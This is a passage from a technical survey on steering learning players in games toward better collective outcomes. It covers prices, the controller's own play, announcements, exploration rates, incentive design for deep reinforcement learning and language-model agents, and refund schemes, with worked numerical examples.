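If the probing decays more slowly, the first part shrinks and the second grows. The best balance is γ = 1/(4n + 2), which makes average regret shrink roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the average budget imbalance as H^(−1/(4n+2)). With two quantities in the state (n = 2), halving the regret bound takes about 32 times as many seasons, and halving the budget bound about 1,000 times as many.

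Zhang, Li and colleagues simulated three countries that polluted two shared bodies of water. With probing, average regret and the average budget imbalance both approached zero. They used γ = 0.03, so the probing in season 1,000 was still 81% as large as in the first. The estimates from a method without probing stopped improving at a much larger error, and the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix barely grew. That method also used a different estimator, but the eigenvalue's slow growth suggests that the lack of variation was the main problem. They reported regret only for the method with probing, so the simulation does not show how much worse the other method was at steering the countries.

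### When the true rule is outside the assumed class

A finite list of candidate learning rules rarely contains the exact one. Huang and colleagues bound the resulting error when the closest candidate's predictions differ from the true rule's by at most ε₀ in each round, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. Over T rounds, the expected outcome can differ from the simulated one by up to T·ε₀ times the best possible score, and the error in total payments can grow with T². Guaranteeing an outcome error of at most 1% of the best score over 500 rounds requires an ε₀ of at most 0.00002.

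Players with a longer memory also fall outside the basic model. If they react only to the last m rounds, the controller can treat those rounds together as the current state, which makes the problem about m times as large. This works for a short memory, but not for a player that weighs its whole history, as many low-regret algorithms do.

Polynomials can approximate any smooth learning rule, but small errors in the predicted speed of change can build up over time. Under the bound of Canyakmaz and colleagues, such an error grows by a factor of at most 1 + LT·e^(LT) when L is at least 1. Here T is the length of the forecast, and L limits how fast the rule varies with the players' strategies. With L = 1, the factor is 3.7 for a forecast of length 1 and 743 for one of length 5. They also tested a learning rule outside their polynomial class, a ratio of polynomials. Even with 50 observations, play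 ended about 0.10 from the target on average, which was still half the neural network's error.

If the controller assumes the wrong form for the players' preferences, the price it sets can stay wrong permanently. Vasileiou and colleagues tested their scheme on players whose costs contained cosines, while the controller fitted cubic polynomials to the slopes of those costs. The price error fell at first, then levelled off above zero.

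For example, suppose the slope of a single player's reward is 20 − x², where x is the number of units it uses. The target is 4 units, so the right price is 4. The controller assumes the slope is linear in x and probes with prices of 16 and −5, at which the player uses 2 and 5 units. The line through these points gives a price of 2 at the target, but at that price the player uses 4.24 units. Repeating the same probes produces the same line. A controller that raises the price while usage is above 4 reaches the target without assuming any shape for the slope.

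## Can players be steered without changing their rewards?

A controller that can't tax or pay players can still steer them by joining the game, choosing what to tell them about each other, or changing a setting in their learning rule. These methods save money, but each works only in some games. As with prices, once the steering ends, players stay at an outcome only if it was already an equilibrium of the original game.

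### Steering through play

Suppose the controller is one participant in a game and another participant, the learner, uses follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). This is a family of rules that includes many standard low-regret algorithms. The learner keeps a running total, for each of its actions, of what that action would have earned so far. If y lists these totals, the learner plays the mixture x, a list of probabilities, that maximises

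⟨x, y⟩ − h(x).

The first term favours actions with high totals. The function h, called the regulariser, is strictly convex and keeps the learner from putting all its weight on the action with the highest total. If h is Σxᵢ ln xᵢ, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics from the previous section, and the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their totals.

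Let A be the learner's payoff matrix, with a row for each of its actions and a column for each of the controller's. When the controller plays a mixture u, the total payoffs of the learner's actions grow at the rates Au. The learner takes these payoffs as given, so the controller can use u as its control signal. Zhang, Du and Dong ask when the controller can steer the learner from any mixture that gives every action positive probability to any other such mixture.

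The controller first needs a way to hold the learner still. A neutralising strategy is a mixture u₀ against which all the learner's actions earn the same. The totals then grow at equal rates, the differences between them stay fixed, and the learner stops moving. If u₀ also uses every action the controller has, the controller can shift its play away from u₀ in any direction or its opposite, so it can undo every push it gives. Zhang, Du and Dong prove that the controller can reach every such mixture exactly when two conditions hold:

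1. Some neutralising strategy gives every controller action a positive probability.
2. After subtracting each column's average from that column, A has rank n − 1, where n is the number of the learner's actions.

The second condition means that the pushes cover all n − 1 independent differences between the totals. Together, the conditions require the controller to have at least as many actions as the learner. Both conditions are the same for any smooth h.

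Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. The learner earns:

| | Controller plays rock | Controller plays paper | Controller plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, if the controller plays each action a third of the time, all the learner's actions earn the same on average, so a replicator learner's mixture doesn't change. Suppose the learner also starts at a third each, and the controller wants it to play rock half the time and the others a quarter each. Rock's total payoff must then get ahead of each of the other two by ln 2, about 0.69. If the controller plays rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds, rock earns 2/3 per unit of time and the other actions earn −1/3, so rock's lead grows by 1 per unit of time. After 0.69 units the controller returns to equal probabilities, and the learner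 stays at the new mixture. Because the game is zero-sum, the controller loses what the learner gains, about 0.06 in total.

If one entry is changed so that the learner earns 3 when both play scissors, the rank is still 2, but the controller's only neutralising strategy is to play rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third and paper never. The learner's total payoff for paper plus its total for scissors, minus twice its total for rock, grows at three times the controller's probability of playing paper, so the controller can never lower it. For a replicator learner, this means that the product of the probabilities of paper and scissors, divided by the square of rock's, can never fall. This ratio is 1 at the starting mixture and 1/4 at the target, so the learner cannot reach the target.

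A learner with a strictly dominant action can't be neutralised. But in the Stag Hunt, a controller can neutralise the other player by hunting two thirds of the time. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, a controller that always hunts moves a replicator learner from hunting a third of the time to hunting 99% of the time in about 26 units of time. For the first 7 units, the controller would have earned more by gathering.

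In the usage game, by contrast, steering one player through the other's actions is a poor substitute for charging a price. Player 1 stays at 4 units only if player 2 uses 8, which reduces welfare to 56, well below the 75 under selfish play.

### Several learners at once

Steering several learners is harder than steering one because a single strategy u pushes them all at the same time. Zhang, Du and Dong construct a game with three learners, each with two actions, and a controller with three actions. The controller can push the learners' three action probabilities in only two independent directions, but it can still reach every combination of probabilities because the order of the pushes matters.

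Suppose h is half the sum of the squared probabilities. The controller raises learner 1's probability of its first action by 0.1, then raises learner 2's by the same amount. It then lowers learner 1's probability by 0.1, followed by learner 2's. The first two learners are back where they started, but learner 3's probability has risen by 0.02 because its payoffs depended on what the others were doing during each step. Repeating the loop raises learner 3's probability further, and running it backwards lowers it again.

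The theorem behind this example requires a strategy that neutralises all the learners whatever they are currently playing, and such sequences of pushes must cover every direction. A second theorem drops the neutralising strategy if the learners circle through the same states forever while the controller plays all its actions equally often, because the controller can then wait for them to return. Circling therefore helps here, although it stops a slow price from working. Both theorems give only sufficient conditions.

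All these results assume continuous time and a controller that knows the payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies whether a participant without full knowledge of the game can learn to steer a no-regret learner. The participant seeks only the best outcome it can get for itself by committing first and letting the learner respond.

### Announcing an aggregate

In an aggregative game, a player's reward depends on its own action and on an aggregate such as average usage. If the players learn the aggregate from the controller, the controller's announcement is a control signal.

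In *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control*, Grammatico, Parise and colleagues (2014) let a coordinator announce a stand-in for the population average. Each player treats this figure as fixed and chooses its best action. The coordinator then observes the true average and revises the announcement.

The same procedure works with totals. The rewards in the usage game can be written as xᵢ(20 − 0.5xᵢ − T), where T is total usage, so a player that takes T as fixed uses 20 − T units. Announcing a total of 12 leads to actual usage of 16. Announcing 16 then leads to 8, and announcing 8 leads to 24, so the swings grow if the coordinator always announces the latest total. If it instead moves its announcement a quarter of the way toward the latest total each time, it announces 12, 13, 13.25 and so on, and settles at 13.33, where the announced total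 matches actual usage.

Each player then uses 6.67 units instead of the equilibrium 5, because it ignores its own contribution to the total. This error is large with two players. Grammatico and colleagues prove that with N players, none of whom dominates the average, the most any player could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Their scheme therefore brings a large population close to a Nash equilibrium, but it does not correct the externality.

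Grammatico (2016), in *Dynamic Control of Agents playing Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints*, adds a collective requirement, such as a capacity limit on the average. The broadcast signal is

Cσ + Kλ,

where σ is the stand-in for the average, C is its true effect on the players' marginal costs, λ is a multiplier for the shared limit, and K is a weight that the coordinator chooses. The coordinator updates σ and λ using only the players' average response. With a suitable K and small enough steps, the signal converges from any starting point if each player's private cost is strongly convex. The players then meet the limit, and each one's action is optimal given the signal.

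The term Kλ enters costs exactly as a price does. If nobody collects that price, the players are in effect responding to a false average. In the usage game, the controller could tell each player that the other uses 4 units more than it does. Player i's perceived slope is then 20 − 3xᵢ − (xⱼ + 4), the same as under a price of 4, and both settle at 4 units without paying anything. But each expects to earn 24 and earns 40, and a player that works out why will switch to 5.33 units.

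Some announcements come true because players respond to them. In one of Grammatico's examples, a player that takes the average as given does best to match it. The coordinator can therefore announce any average between −1 and 1, and it will come true.

### Players who check the announcement

In *Steering the aggregative behavior of noncooperative agents*, Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh (2020) model a regulator that tries to bring total demand to a target by announcing a forecast of a price it does not control. Each player acts on a weighted average of the forecast and its own guess. The weight on the forecast represents the player's trust in it, which rises while the forecast error is below the player's tolerance and falls while the error is above it.

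The regulator adjusts the forecast as it would adjust a price to bring total demand to a target. It never moves the forecast further from the true base price than the least tolerant player accepts. Shakarami and colleagues prove that all players come to trust the forecast fully in finite time. Demand then converges to the target, or to the nearest reachable level if the target is too far away.

Suppose 100 households each use 10 − p units at a price of p, the true price is 4, and every household tolerates a forecast error of up to 0.5. Honest forecasts lead to a total demand of 600, and misleading ones can move it anywhere between about 550 and 650. If the true price also fluctuates by up to 0.2, only 0.3 of the tolerance is left for steering, and the range narrows to 570–630.

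By the same logic, a tolerance of 1 in the usage game would let the controller overstate the other player's usage by 1. Both players would then use 4.75 units, and welfare would rise to 77.2, achieving a little under half of the possible gain.

A small misreport therefore passes this kind of checking indefinitely. This result depends on players reacting only to the size of each error. At the target, the forecast is usually off in the same direction every time, so a player that averaged its past errors would notice the bias.

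### Changing how much players explore

Many learning rules have a setting for how often a player tries actions that look inferior. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017), players choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimated payoff/T), where T is the exploration rate. At T = 0 they always take the action that looks best, and as T grows their choices approach uniform randomness. When the probabilities stand for the shares of different types in a population, exploration represents mutation.

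In their example, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2 if both choose the first action. They earn 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Play starts near the second, worse equilibrium:

| Player 1's exploration rate | Player 1 chooses first action | Player 2 chooses first action | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at the start | 0.05 | 0.14 | 7.5 |
| raised to 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 5.1 |
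| lowered back to 1 | 0.997 | 0.73 | 8.7 |

Player 2's exploration rate stays at 2 while player 1's is raised and then lowered. When player 1's rate is 5, the rest point near the worse equilibrium no longer exists, so play has to move away. When the rate comes back down, play settles near the better equilibrium instead of returning. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. If both players then stop exploring, player 1 first, welfare rises to 12. Player 2 prefers the worse equilibrium, so its rate has to stay above 1.44 while player 1's rate is changing, or player 1 will follow it back there.

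The method cannot move players from the gathering equilibrium to the better hunting equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts at least two thirds of the time, and a partner acting completely at random hunts only half the time. More exploration therefore pushes both players toward gathering. Yang and colleagues prove a general version for games with two players, two actions each and two such equilibria. If both players lose more by deviating alone from the worse equilibrium than from the better one, changing the exploration rates cannot move play from the worse to the better.

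*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves that tuning exploration can also lead players to a worse equilibrium, with potentially unbounded losses. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), the learning rate strongly affects which equilibrium the players select, though it has no effect on which ones they can reach.

Permanent exploration can also keep players at an outcome better than any equilibrium. In a second example from Yang and colleagues, with one of its small parameters set to 0.1, the best equilibrium has a welfare of 1.2. If player 2 chooses at random while player 1 does not explore, welfare is 1.6. Player 2 then earns 1.05 instead of the 1.1 it earns at the equilibrium, so welfare returns to 1.2 once player 2 stops exploring.

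A controller can set exploration rates directly if it supplies the players' software. With people, it may need a tax instead. A flat tax shrinks the differences between payoffs, which affects choices in the same way as more exploration. Raising player 1's exploration rate from 1 to 5 corresponds to a temporary 80% tax.

### What lasts when control stops

Once control stops, players in the usage game go back to 5 units each, whichever method the controller used, but players in the Stag Hunt can keep hunting together.

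| Method | What the controller needs | Stag Hunt: from gathering to hunting | Usage game: 4 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or payment | power to charge or pay | yes, and payments can fade | yes, while the price lasts |
| Own play | a place in the game | yes, at some cost to itself early on | no |
| Announcement | control over what players observe | yes, and the announcement comes true | only while players accept an error of 4 |
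| Exploration rate | access to the learning rule, or a flat tax | no | no, usage only spreads out around 5 |

An announcement works in the Stag Hunt because players will hunt if they believe their partner hunts more than two thirds of the time. In the usage game, the announcement has to remain false, so unlike a price, it fails once players stop believing it.

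## Does steering work on deep reinforcement learning agents?

Controllers have steered deep reinforcement learning agents to the best collective outcome in small simulated environments, but no general theorem guarantees success. A deep reinforcement learning agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into action probabilities, is a neural network. The agent adjusts the network's weights over many episodes of play to raise its total reward. The environment usually has states, such as the agents' positions on a map, that change with the agents' actions.

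Guarantees are possible even in environments with states. Zhang and colleagues prove that play converges to the social optimum with probability 1 when the state responds linearly to the players' actions and all costs are quadratic, as in the example of countries that share polluted seas. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* proves that a controller can recover social welfare when an agent's actions change the environment and both sides are still learning. Neither result covers a group of neural networks that learn at the same time.

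### What neural networks and states change

The argument for a slow controller requires that each signal lead to exactly one equilibrium and that the players reach it from any starting point. Deep agents generally meet neither condition. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, point out that the Nash equilibria of a general game can form separate groups, which can appear or vanish as a controller changes the rewards. A small change in the signal could then move the players far from where they were. A player's expected reward is also not a concave function of its network's weights, so gradient steps can stop at a policy that is not a best response.

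A new reward also takes time to change a deep agent's behaviour. Players in the usage game respond to a new price within a few rounds, but a deep agent may need thousands of episodes to change as much.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an ordinary reinforcement learner used as the controller fails because of this delay. It evaluates an incentive by welfare in the episode when it makes the offer, which doesn't reflect the incentive's later effect. It can learn only by luck, if it happens to offer the same incentive again in the episode when the earlier offer takes effect.

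### Retraining the players for every candidate

One way around the delay is to wait until the players have finished learning. Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, do this inside a simulation:

1. The controller picks the numbers that define the extra rewards, such as the coefficients of a toll formula.
2. Simulated players learn from scratch under those rewards until play settles.
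3. The controller scores the outcome.
4. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate.

The controller doesn't need a formula for how the equilibrium changes with the rewards, but it must know the players' own rewards well enough to simulate the players. The supporting theory covers Markov potential games. These extend games with a potential function, such as the earlier traffic model, to environments with states.

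In one experiment, the players sent traffic through a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads modelled on part of London. The controller tried to even out the traffic on a chosen set of roads. After testing 150 candidates, it had found three roads to toll. The players' total reward was clearly higher than without tolls, which was the only baseline. The players learned for 6,000 iterations in the final comparison, so the search took 900,000 iterations if they learned for as long with each candidate.

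In a second experiment, 2,000 players chose where to go on a map, like taxi drivers looking for customers, and crowding made a place less attractive. The added rewards brought their distribution almost exactly to the controller's target. Representing the population by its density in the simulation kept the problem manageable despite the number of players.

Mguni and colleagues intend such incentives for real drivers and firms, but they tested them on the same kind of simulated learner that they used in the search. The experiments therefore do not show how well the tolls would work on real drivers or other kinds of learner.

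### Looking one learning step ahead

Instead of waiting, a controller can calculate how its incentives will change the players' next learning step. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, derived a rule for this. Let θᵢ be the parameters of player i's policy, Vᵢ its expected reward from the game and Pᵢ its expected payment from the controller. With step size η, the player's next step is

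Δθᵢ = η·∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Pᵢ),

where ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to θᵢ. If V is the sum of the Vᵢ and the steps are small, welfare after the update is approximately

V + Σ ⟨Δθᵢ, ∇ᵢV⟩.

The payments affect this expression only through the steps Δθᵢ, so the controller adjusts the payments to make the players' next steps raise welfare as much as possible.

In the usage game, raising player i's price by 1 lowers that player's next step by η, which changes the predicted welfare by −η·∂W/∂xᵢ, so the controller moves each price in proportion to −∂W/∂xᵢ. This is the social-gradient flow from the section on finding the optimum without a target, applied at the players' current actions. When each player uses 5 units, ∂W/∂xᵢ is −5 for both, so both prices rise.

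Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on two-player games without states. Each player had a single parameter that set its probability of cooperating, so only the controller used a neural network. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. The players started by cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 episodes, both cooperated in 98.7% of games with the controller and 0.004% without it.

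The controller then stopped, and the players went on learning for another 4,000 episodes. In all three games tested, the highest possible welfare is 6:

| Game | Welfare without controller | Welfare with controller | Welfare after the controller stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.02 | 5.98 | 2.60 |
| Chicken | 5.44 | 5.995 | 5.73 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.00 | 5.96 | 5.99 |

Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium. It broke down in the Prisoner's Dilemma and partly in Chicken, where each player wants to defect only if the other cooperates.

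In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the controller eventually needed to intervene very little to keep the players cooperating. At first, when cooperation was rare, it rewarded cooperation. Once the players usually cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, which was rare by then, so the amounts it handed out fell toward zero. A controller that could only give rewards would have had to keep offsetting each player's gain of 1 from defecting.

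When the controller could only move rewards from one player to the other, both players still cooperated in 91.4% of Prisoner's Dilemma games but only 69.2% of Stag Hunt games. The spread across the ten Stag Hunt runs matches what seven successes and three failures would produce. Moving rewards between players does little when both are gathering and the controller needs to make hunting together more attractive than gathering together.

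These results rely on exact expected rewards, which a controller of deep agents can't usually calculate. When the controller had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, but remained high in the Stag Hunt, at 96.0%. The average extra reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round.

### Neural-network players

Yang and colleagues extended the look-ahead idea to games with states and neural-network players. Their method, MetaGrad, repeats four steps:

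1. The players update their policies on an episode that they played under the current incentives, and the controller keeps track of how each update depended on those incentives.
2. The players play a new episode with the updated policies.
3. The controller measures welfare in the new episode. It then uses the chain rule to work out how different incentives would have changed the updates and, through them, welfare.
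4. The controller adjusts the incentives, and the players use the new episode for their next update.

The controller needs access to the players' weights and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could instead fit a model to each player's observed behaviour.

Yang and colleagues' simplest test was Escape Room. In the five-player version, two players have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other three can leave through a door and gain 10 points each. A selfish player pulls the lever only if the controller gives it a reward of slightly more than 1. Welfare is then 28, or about 26 after subtracting the controller's rewards. MetaGrad reached this optimum. It also reached the optimum of about 40, after the same subtraction, in a ten-player version where five players have to pull the lever. With an ordinary reinforcement learner as the controller, only one of eight runs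 succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good training settings. The rule of Baumann and colleagues became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues applied it to games with states.

In the second environment, Cleanup, two players saw a 7×7 map as an image. They earned rewards by collecting apples, which grew more slowly as waste built up. Clearing the waste earned nothing and let the other player take the apples. With MetaGrad, one player learned to clean while the other collected, and welfare was high. With the ordinary reinforcement learner, both players cleaned only occasionally and competed for the apples that appeared.

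The largest test was a simulated economy on a 15×15 map, where players with different skills gathered resources, traded them and built houses. The controller set the rates for seven tax brackets and divided the revenue equally among the players. Its objective was total income multiplied by a measure of equality, which differs from the sum of the players' rewards. Over four runs of 200,000 episodes, MetaGrad scored higher than both US federal tax rates and the ordinary reinforcement learner. Compared with the federal rates, equality was somewhat lower, but players built and traded much more.

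The result was less stable when the players had first learned in an economy without taxes. MetaGrad still beat the federal rates in three of the four runs, but in the fourth its score dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes.

The gap between MetaGrad and the ordinary reinforcement learner was much smaller in the economy than in Escape Room. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the controller receives. Players in the economy earn something under any tax, so even an ordinary controller can follow their behaviour. In Escape Room, a payment below 1 changes nothing, so the controller gets no sign that a slightly larger one would work.

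### How quickly the incentives change

MetaGrad adjusts the incentives after every update by the players, without waiting for their behavior to settle. This can cause problems, as happened in one run in the tax economy. By episode 1,300, high taxes on skilled players had made incomes nearly equal, and the controller's score peaked. The players then learned that they no longer benefited from high earnings, and by episode 8,900 they were doing less than at any other point examined. The controller changed the taxes, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000.

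A controller in the usage game makes the same mistake if it compares two prices after a single round. Looking one learning step ahead does not help if the harm appears thousands of steps later. *The Good Shepherd* instead builds controllers to perform well over the whole course of the players' learning, so the later fall in activity would count against the tax.

A slower controller might have avoided the high taxes, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. They updated the controller once per player update in every experiment with MetaGrad. Baumann and colleagues gave the controller and the players the same step size by default. Mguni and colleagues instead waited for the players to settle before updating the controller, because simultaneous updates generally have no convergence guarantee. The three sets of experiments also differ in their games, players and search methods, so we cannot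 tell from comparing them whether slow adaptation helps deep agents.

### Differentiating through an equilibrium

Waiting for the agents to reach equilibrium is slow if the controller has to try many candidate incentives. In *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of candidates by calculating the hypergradient at each equilibrium, which shows how to improve the incentives. They also gave each player a small bonus for being unpredictable, which is enough to make the equilibrium unique in two-player zero-sum games.

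The tests used a rock-paper-scissors game on a 5×5 map and a predator-prey game on a 7×7 map, both with neural-network players. The controller could adjust two bonuses placed on the map. The new method needed about 5 rounds of retraining, compared with about 12 for the Bayesian optimisation used by Mguni and colleagues and 100 for a fixed grid search. Each round took 3.5 hours with the new method and 3 hours with the others, so the totals were roughly 18, 36 and 300 hours.

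The controller was meant to make the players explore more of the map. The game was zero-sum, so the players' rewards always added up to zero and the experiment could not test whether steering raises welfare. Wang and colleagues also replaced the learning algorithms covered by their convergence proof with a more practical one.

Thoma and colleagues avoid retraining altogether by using a neural network that has already learned to predict equilibria. Their method, Deep Incentive Design, trains a second network, the generator, to design incentives:

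1. The generator reads a description of a problem and outputs payments or taxes, which define a game.
2. The pretrained network predicts the equilibrium of that game.
3. The controller's objective is evaluated at the predicted equilibrium.
4. The slope of the objective passes back through the pretrained network, which stays fixed, and the generator adjusts its weights.

The method uses correlated and coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. A game may have many of these too, but they form a convex set, so the method can always pick the single most random one. It also accepts equilibria in which each player could gain up to 0.01 by deviating, which makes the chosen equilibrium change gradually with the payments.

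One generator can handle a whole class of problems. In the contract problems, an employer sees only the result of two workers' actions and promises payments that depend on that result. Thoma and colleagues give the example of a father who finds a Christmas tree standing, burnt down or not set up, but doesn't know which of his two children helped. In the scheduling problems, each player chooses a machine for its job, and the controller uses taxes to shorten the time until the busiest machine finishes. The games had 2 to 16 actions per player.

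The improvements shrank when Thoma and colleagues replaced the pretrained network with an exact solver:

| Problem and equilibrium | Change with predicted equilibrium | Change with exact solver | Problems made worse, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | +0.25 | +0.05 | 48% |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | +0.33 | +0.20 | 25% |
| Scheduling, correlated | −0.34 | −0.10 | 43% |
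| Scheduling, coarse correlated | −0.21 | −0.05 | 16% |

For contracts, the table shows the change in the employer's payoff, net of payments to the workers. For scheduling, it shows the change in finishing time, so a negative number is an improvement. Neither measures the players' total welfare.

Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to exploit errors in the pretrained network. They suggest continuing to train that network on the games the generator produces. A local search that started from the generator's contracts also found better ones, raising the employer's gain from 0.05 to 0.29 with correlated equilibria and the exact solver.

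Real learners could widen the gap further, because the exact solver still picks the most random equilibrium, while no-regret players approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria and may end up at a different one. The experiments test the design of incentives for a predicted equilibrium, but not whether deep agents would reach that equilibrium, since no player learns in them.

### Convergence to the wrong incentives

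A method can be proven to converge and still settle on poor incentives. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) study a leader who pays several players, each with its own problem in an environment with states. The players do not affect each other, but the leader's reward depends on all their actions.

The leader chooses payments x together with policies θ for the players, subject to

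Σ Vᵢ(θᵢ; x) − Σ Vᵢ\*(x) ≥ 0.

Vᵢ is player i's expected reward, including payments, and Vᵢ\* is the most it could get. Vᵢ cannot exceed Vᵢ\*, so the condition holds only if every player's policy is a best response. If a player has several best responses, the leader may assume it picks the one the leader prefers.

The algorithm updates payments and policies at the same time. It follows the gradient of the leader's objective and adds enough of the gradient of the condition to move the players toward their best responses. It avoids calculating the second derivatives in the hypergradient but has to calculate each player's best response to the current payments.

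Wei and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change improves the leader's objective to first order without violating the condition. After N rounds with step size s, the smallest error so far is at most of order √s + 1/√(sN). With a fixed step size, this bound levels off at a value proportional to √s. If the step size is instead set proportional to 1/√N, the bound falls as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

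A small example from Wei and colleagues shows why a stationary point may be a poor solution. One player will change its destination for a payment of 1, and another will do so for a payment of 2. The leader gains 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do. Its best choice is to pay only the first player, for a net gain of 4. But if it starts by paying nothing, raising the payment slightly costs money without changing anyone's behaviour, so the algorithm stays at a net gain of zero. Tolls that are too small to affect traffic cause a similar problem.

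The same problem appeared in a test with two robots on a 6×6 map. Each robot earned 10 for reaching a flag and 8 for reaching either of two other goals, where the leader wanted them to go. The payments started at 2 per robot, and the result depended on the robots' starting policies:

| Starting policies | Final payments | Leader's reward minus the cost of payments |
|---|---|---|
| best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
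| best policies for the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| one robot likely to reach a lesser goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The first row best matches a controller whose players have already adapted to its incentives, and it has the worst result. The algorithm succeeded only when it started from policies that already suited the leader. The robots' policies were tables that listed a probability for each action in each state, so the convergence theorem does not cover neural networks.

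### Players that are language models

Language-model agents can respond to incentives without any change to their weights, because they can use new information in the text they read. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses them to simulate an economy. Each agent has a persona, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution or a public servant who is content with moderate taxes. Another language model, the planner, sets the taxes. It is told how well off the agents are and revises the taxes in text, without a formula for how agents respond to them.

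The planner reached social welfare similar to that of tax rates based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, a standard benchmark for optimal taxation. However, *LLM Economist* calculated this benchmark from the simulation's own solutions, so it was not fully independent. The match therefore shows that a language model can find good taxes for this simulated population by trial and revision. It is weaker evidence about how agents with other personas, or people, would respond to the same taxes.

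## Who pays for steering, and can players exploit the controller?

If the controller charges a price and keeps the money, the players pay for steering and can end up worse off even though welfare rises. Refunds can solve this. Players can exploit the controller if they are large enough to move the price and patient enough to wait for it to change.

### Returning the money

At the price of 4 in the usage game, each player keeps 24, compared with 37.5 without steering, so both would prefer no price. A rebate of 16 to each player, regardless of usage, raises the amount each keeps to 40.

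To announce this rebate, the controller has to know in advance how much it will collect. It could instead split the revenue equally in every round. Player i's net payment is then

a·xᵢ − a(xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 = a(xᵢ − xⱼ)/2.

Each player gets back half of what it pays for an extra unit, so the effective price is a/2, and the controller must charge a = 8 to bring usage down to 4 units each. A controller that raises the price while total usage exceeds 8 reaches this price without any change to its rule, but one that moves the price toward the measured externality stops too early, leaving usage at 4.44 units each. With n players the effective price is a(1 − 1/n), so the problem gets smaller as the group grows.

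The controller can also avoid it by giving each player's payment to the others. Player i then pays a·xᵢ and receives a·xⱼ, so an extra unit costs player i the full a. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for clients who train a shared model on their own data. The formula reimburses a share of each client's costs and charges the client the same share of the other clients' average cost, so the payments always add up to zero.

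Economists call this property budget balance. The corresponding requirement for players is individual rationality, or participation, which means that no player should do worse under the scheme than under its alternative. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) requires both properties only at the Nash equilibrium. The fixed rebate balances the budget there, but if both players were still each using 5 units at a price of 4, the controller would collect 40 and return 32. The two revenue-sharing rules balance the budget in every round.

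Whether players would choose to join a scheme depends on their alternative. A payoff of 24 is enough if they would otherwise stay out and earn nothing. If the alternative is the equilibrium without steering, 24 is too little but 40 is enough. A third possibility is that one player can leave the scheme and keep using the facility. If player 1 paid nothing while player 2 still faced a price of 4, they would use 5.5 and 3.5 units, and player 1 would earn 45.4, which is more than 40. Refunds can make both players prefer the scheme to no scheme, but the controller still needs the power to collect payment.

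*When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) proves that whenever road tolls lower the total cost of travel, some refund leaves every user at least as well off as without tolls. In the earlier two-road example, travel time plus toll came to an hour for everyone, the same as without the toll, so an equal refund worth 15 minutes per driver leaves everyone 15 minutes better off.

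### The best outcome at which nobody loses

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies how much welfare a controller can achieve if payments must always add up to zero and no player may end up with less than its payoff at a baseline, such as the equilibrium without steering. The controller's objective may be something other than the sum of the rewards, such as a weighted sum or the sum minus environmental damage.

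Since payments cancel, the players' net payoffs add up to the sum of their rewards. If nobody loses, that sum must be at least as high at the target as at the baseline. The converse also holds: if the sum has risen by S, the controller can give every player its baseline payoff plus a share of S. The controller therefore maximises its own welfare measure subject to

Σ rᵢ(x) ≥ Σ rᵢ(baseline).

Yan and colleagues also require the steered equilibrium to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other actions would make one player better off, after payments, without making another worse off. This does not restrict the target further with three or more players, but with two, the sum of the rewards must also have zero slope in at least one player's action. A small change in player 1's action at equilibrium has no first-order effect on player 1's net payoff, so any change in the total goes to player 2.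 If both slopes were nonzero, each player could raise the other's net payoff with almost no loss to its own, and both would gain.

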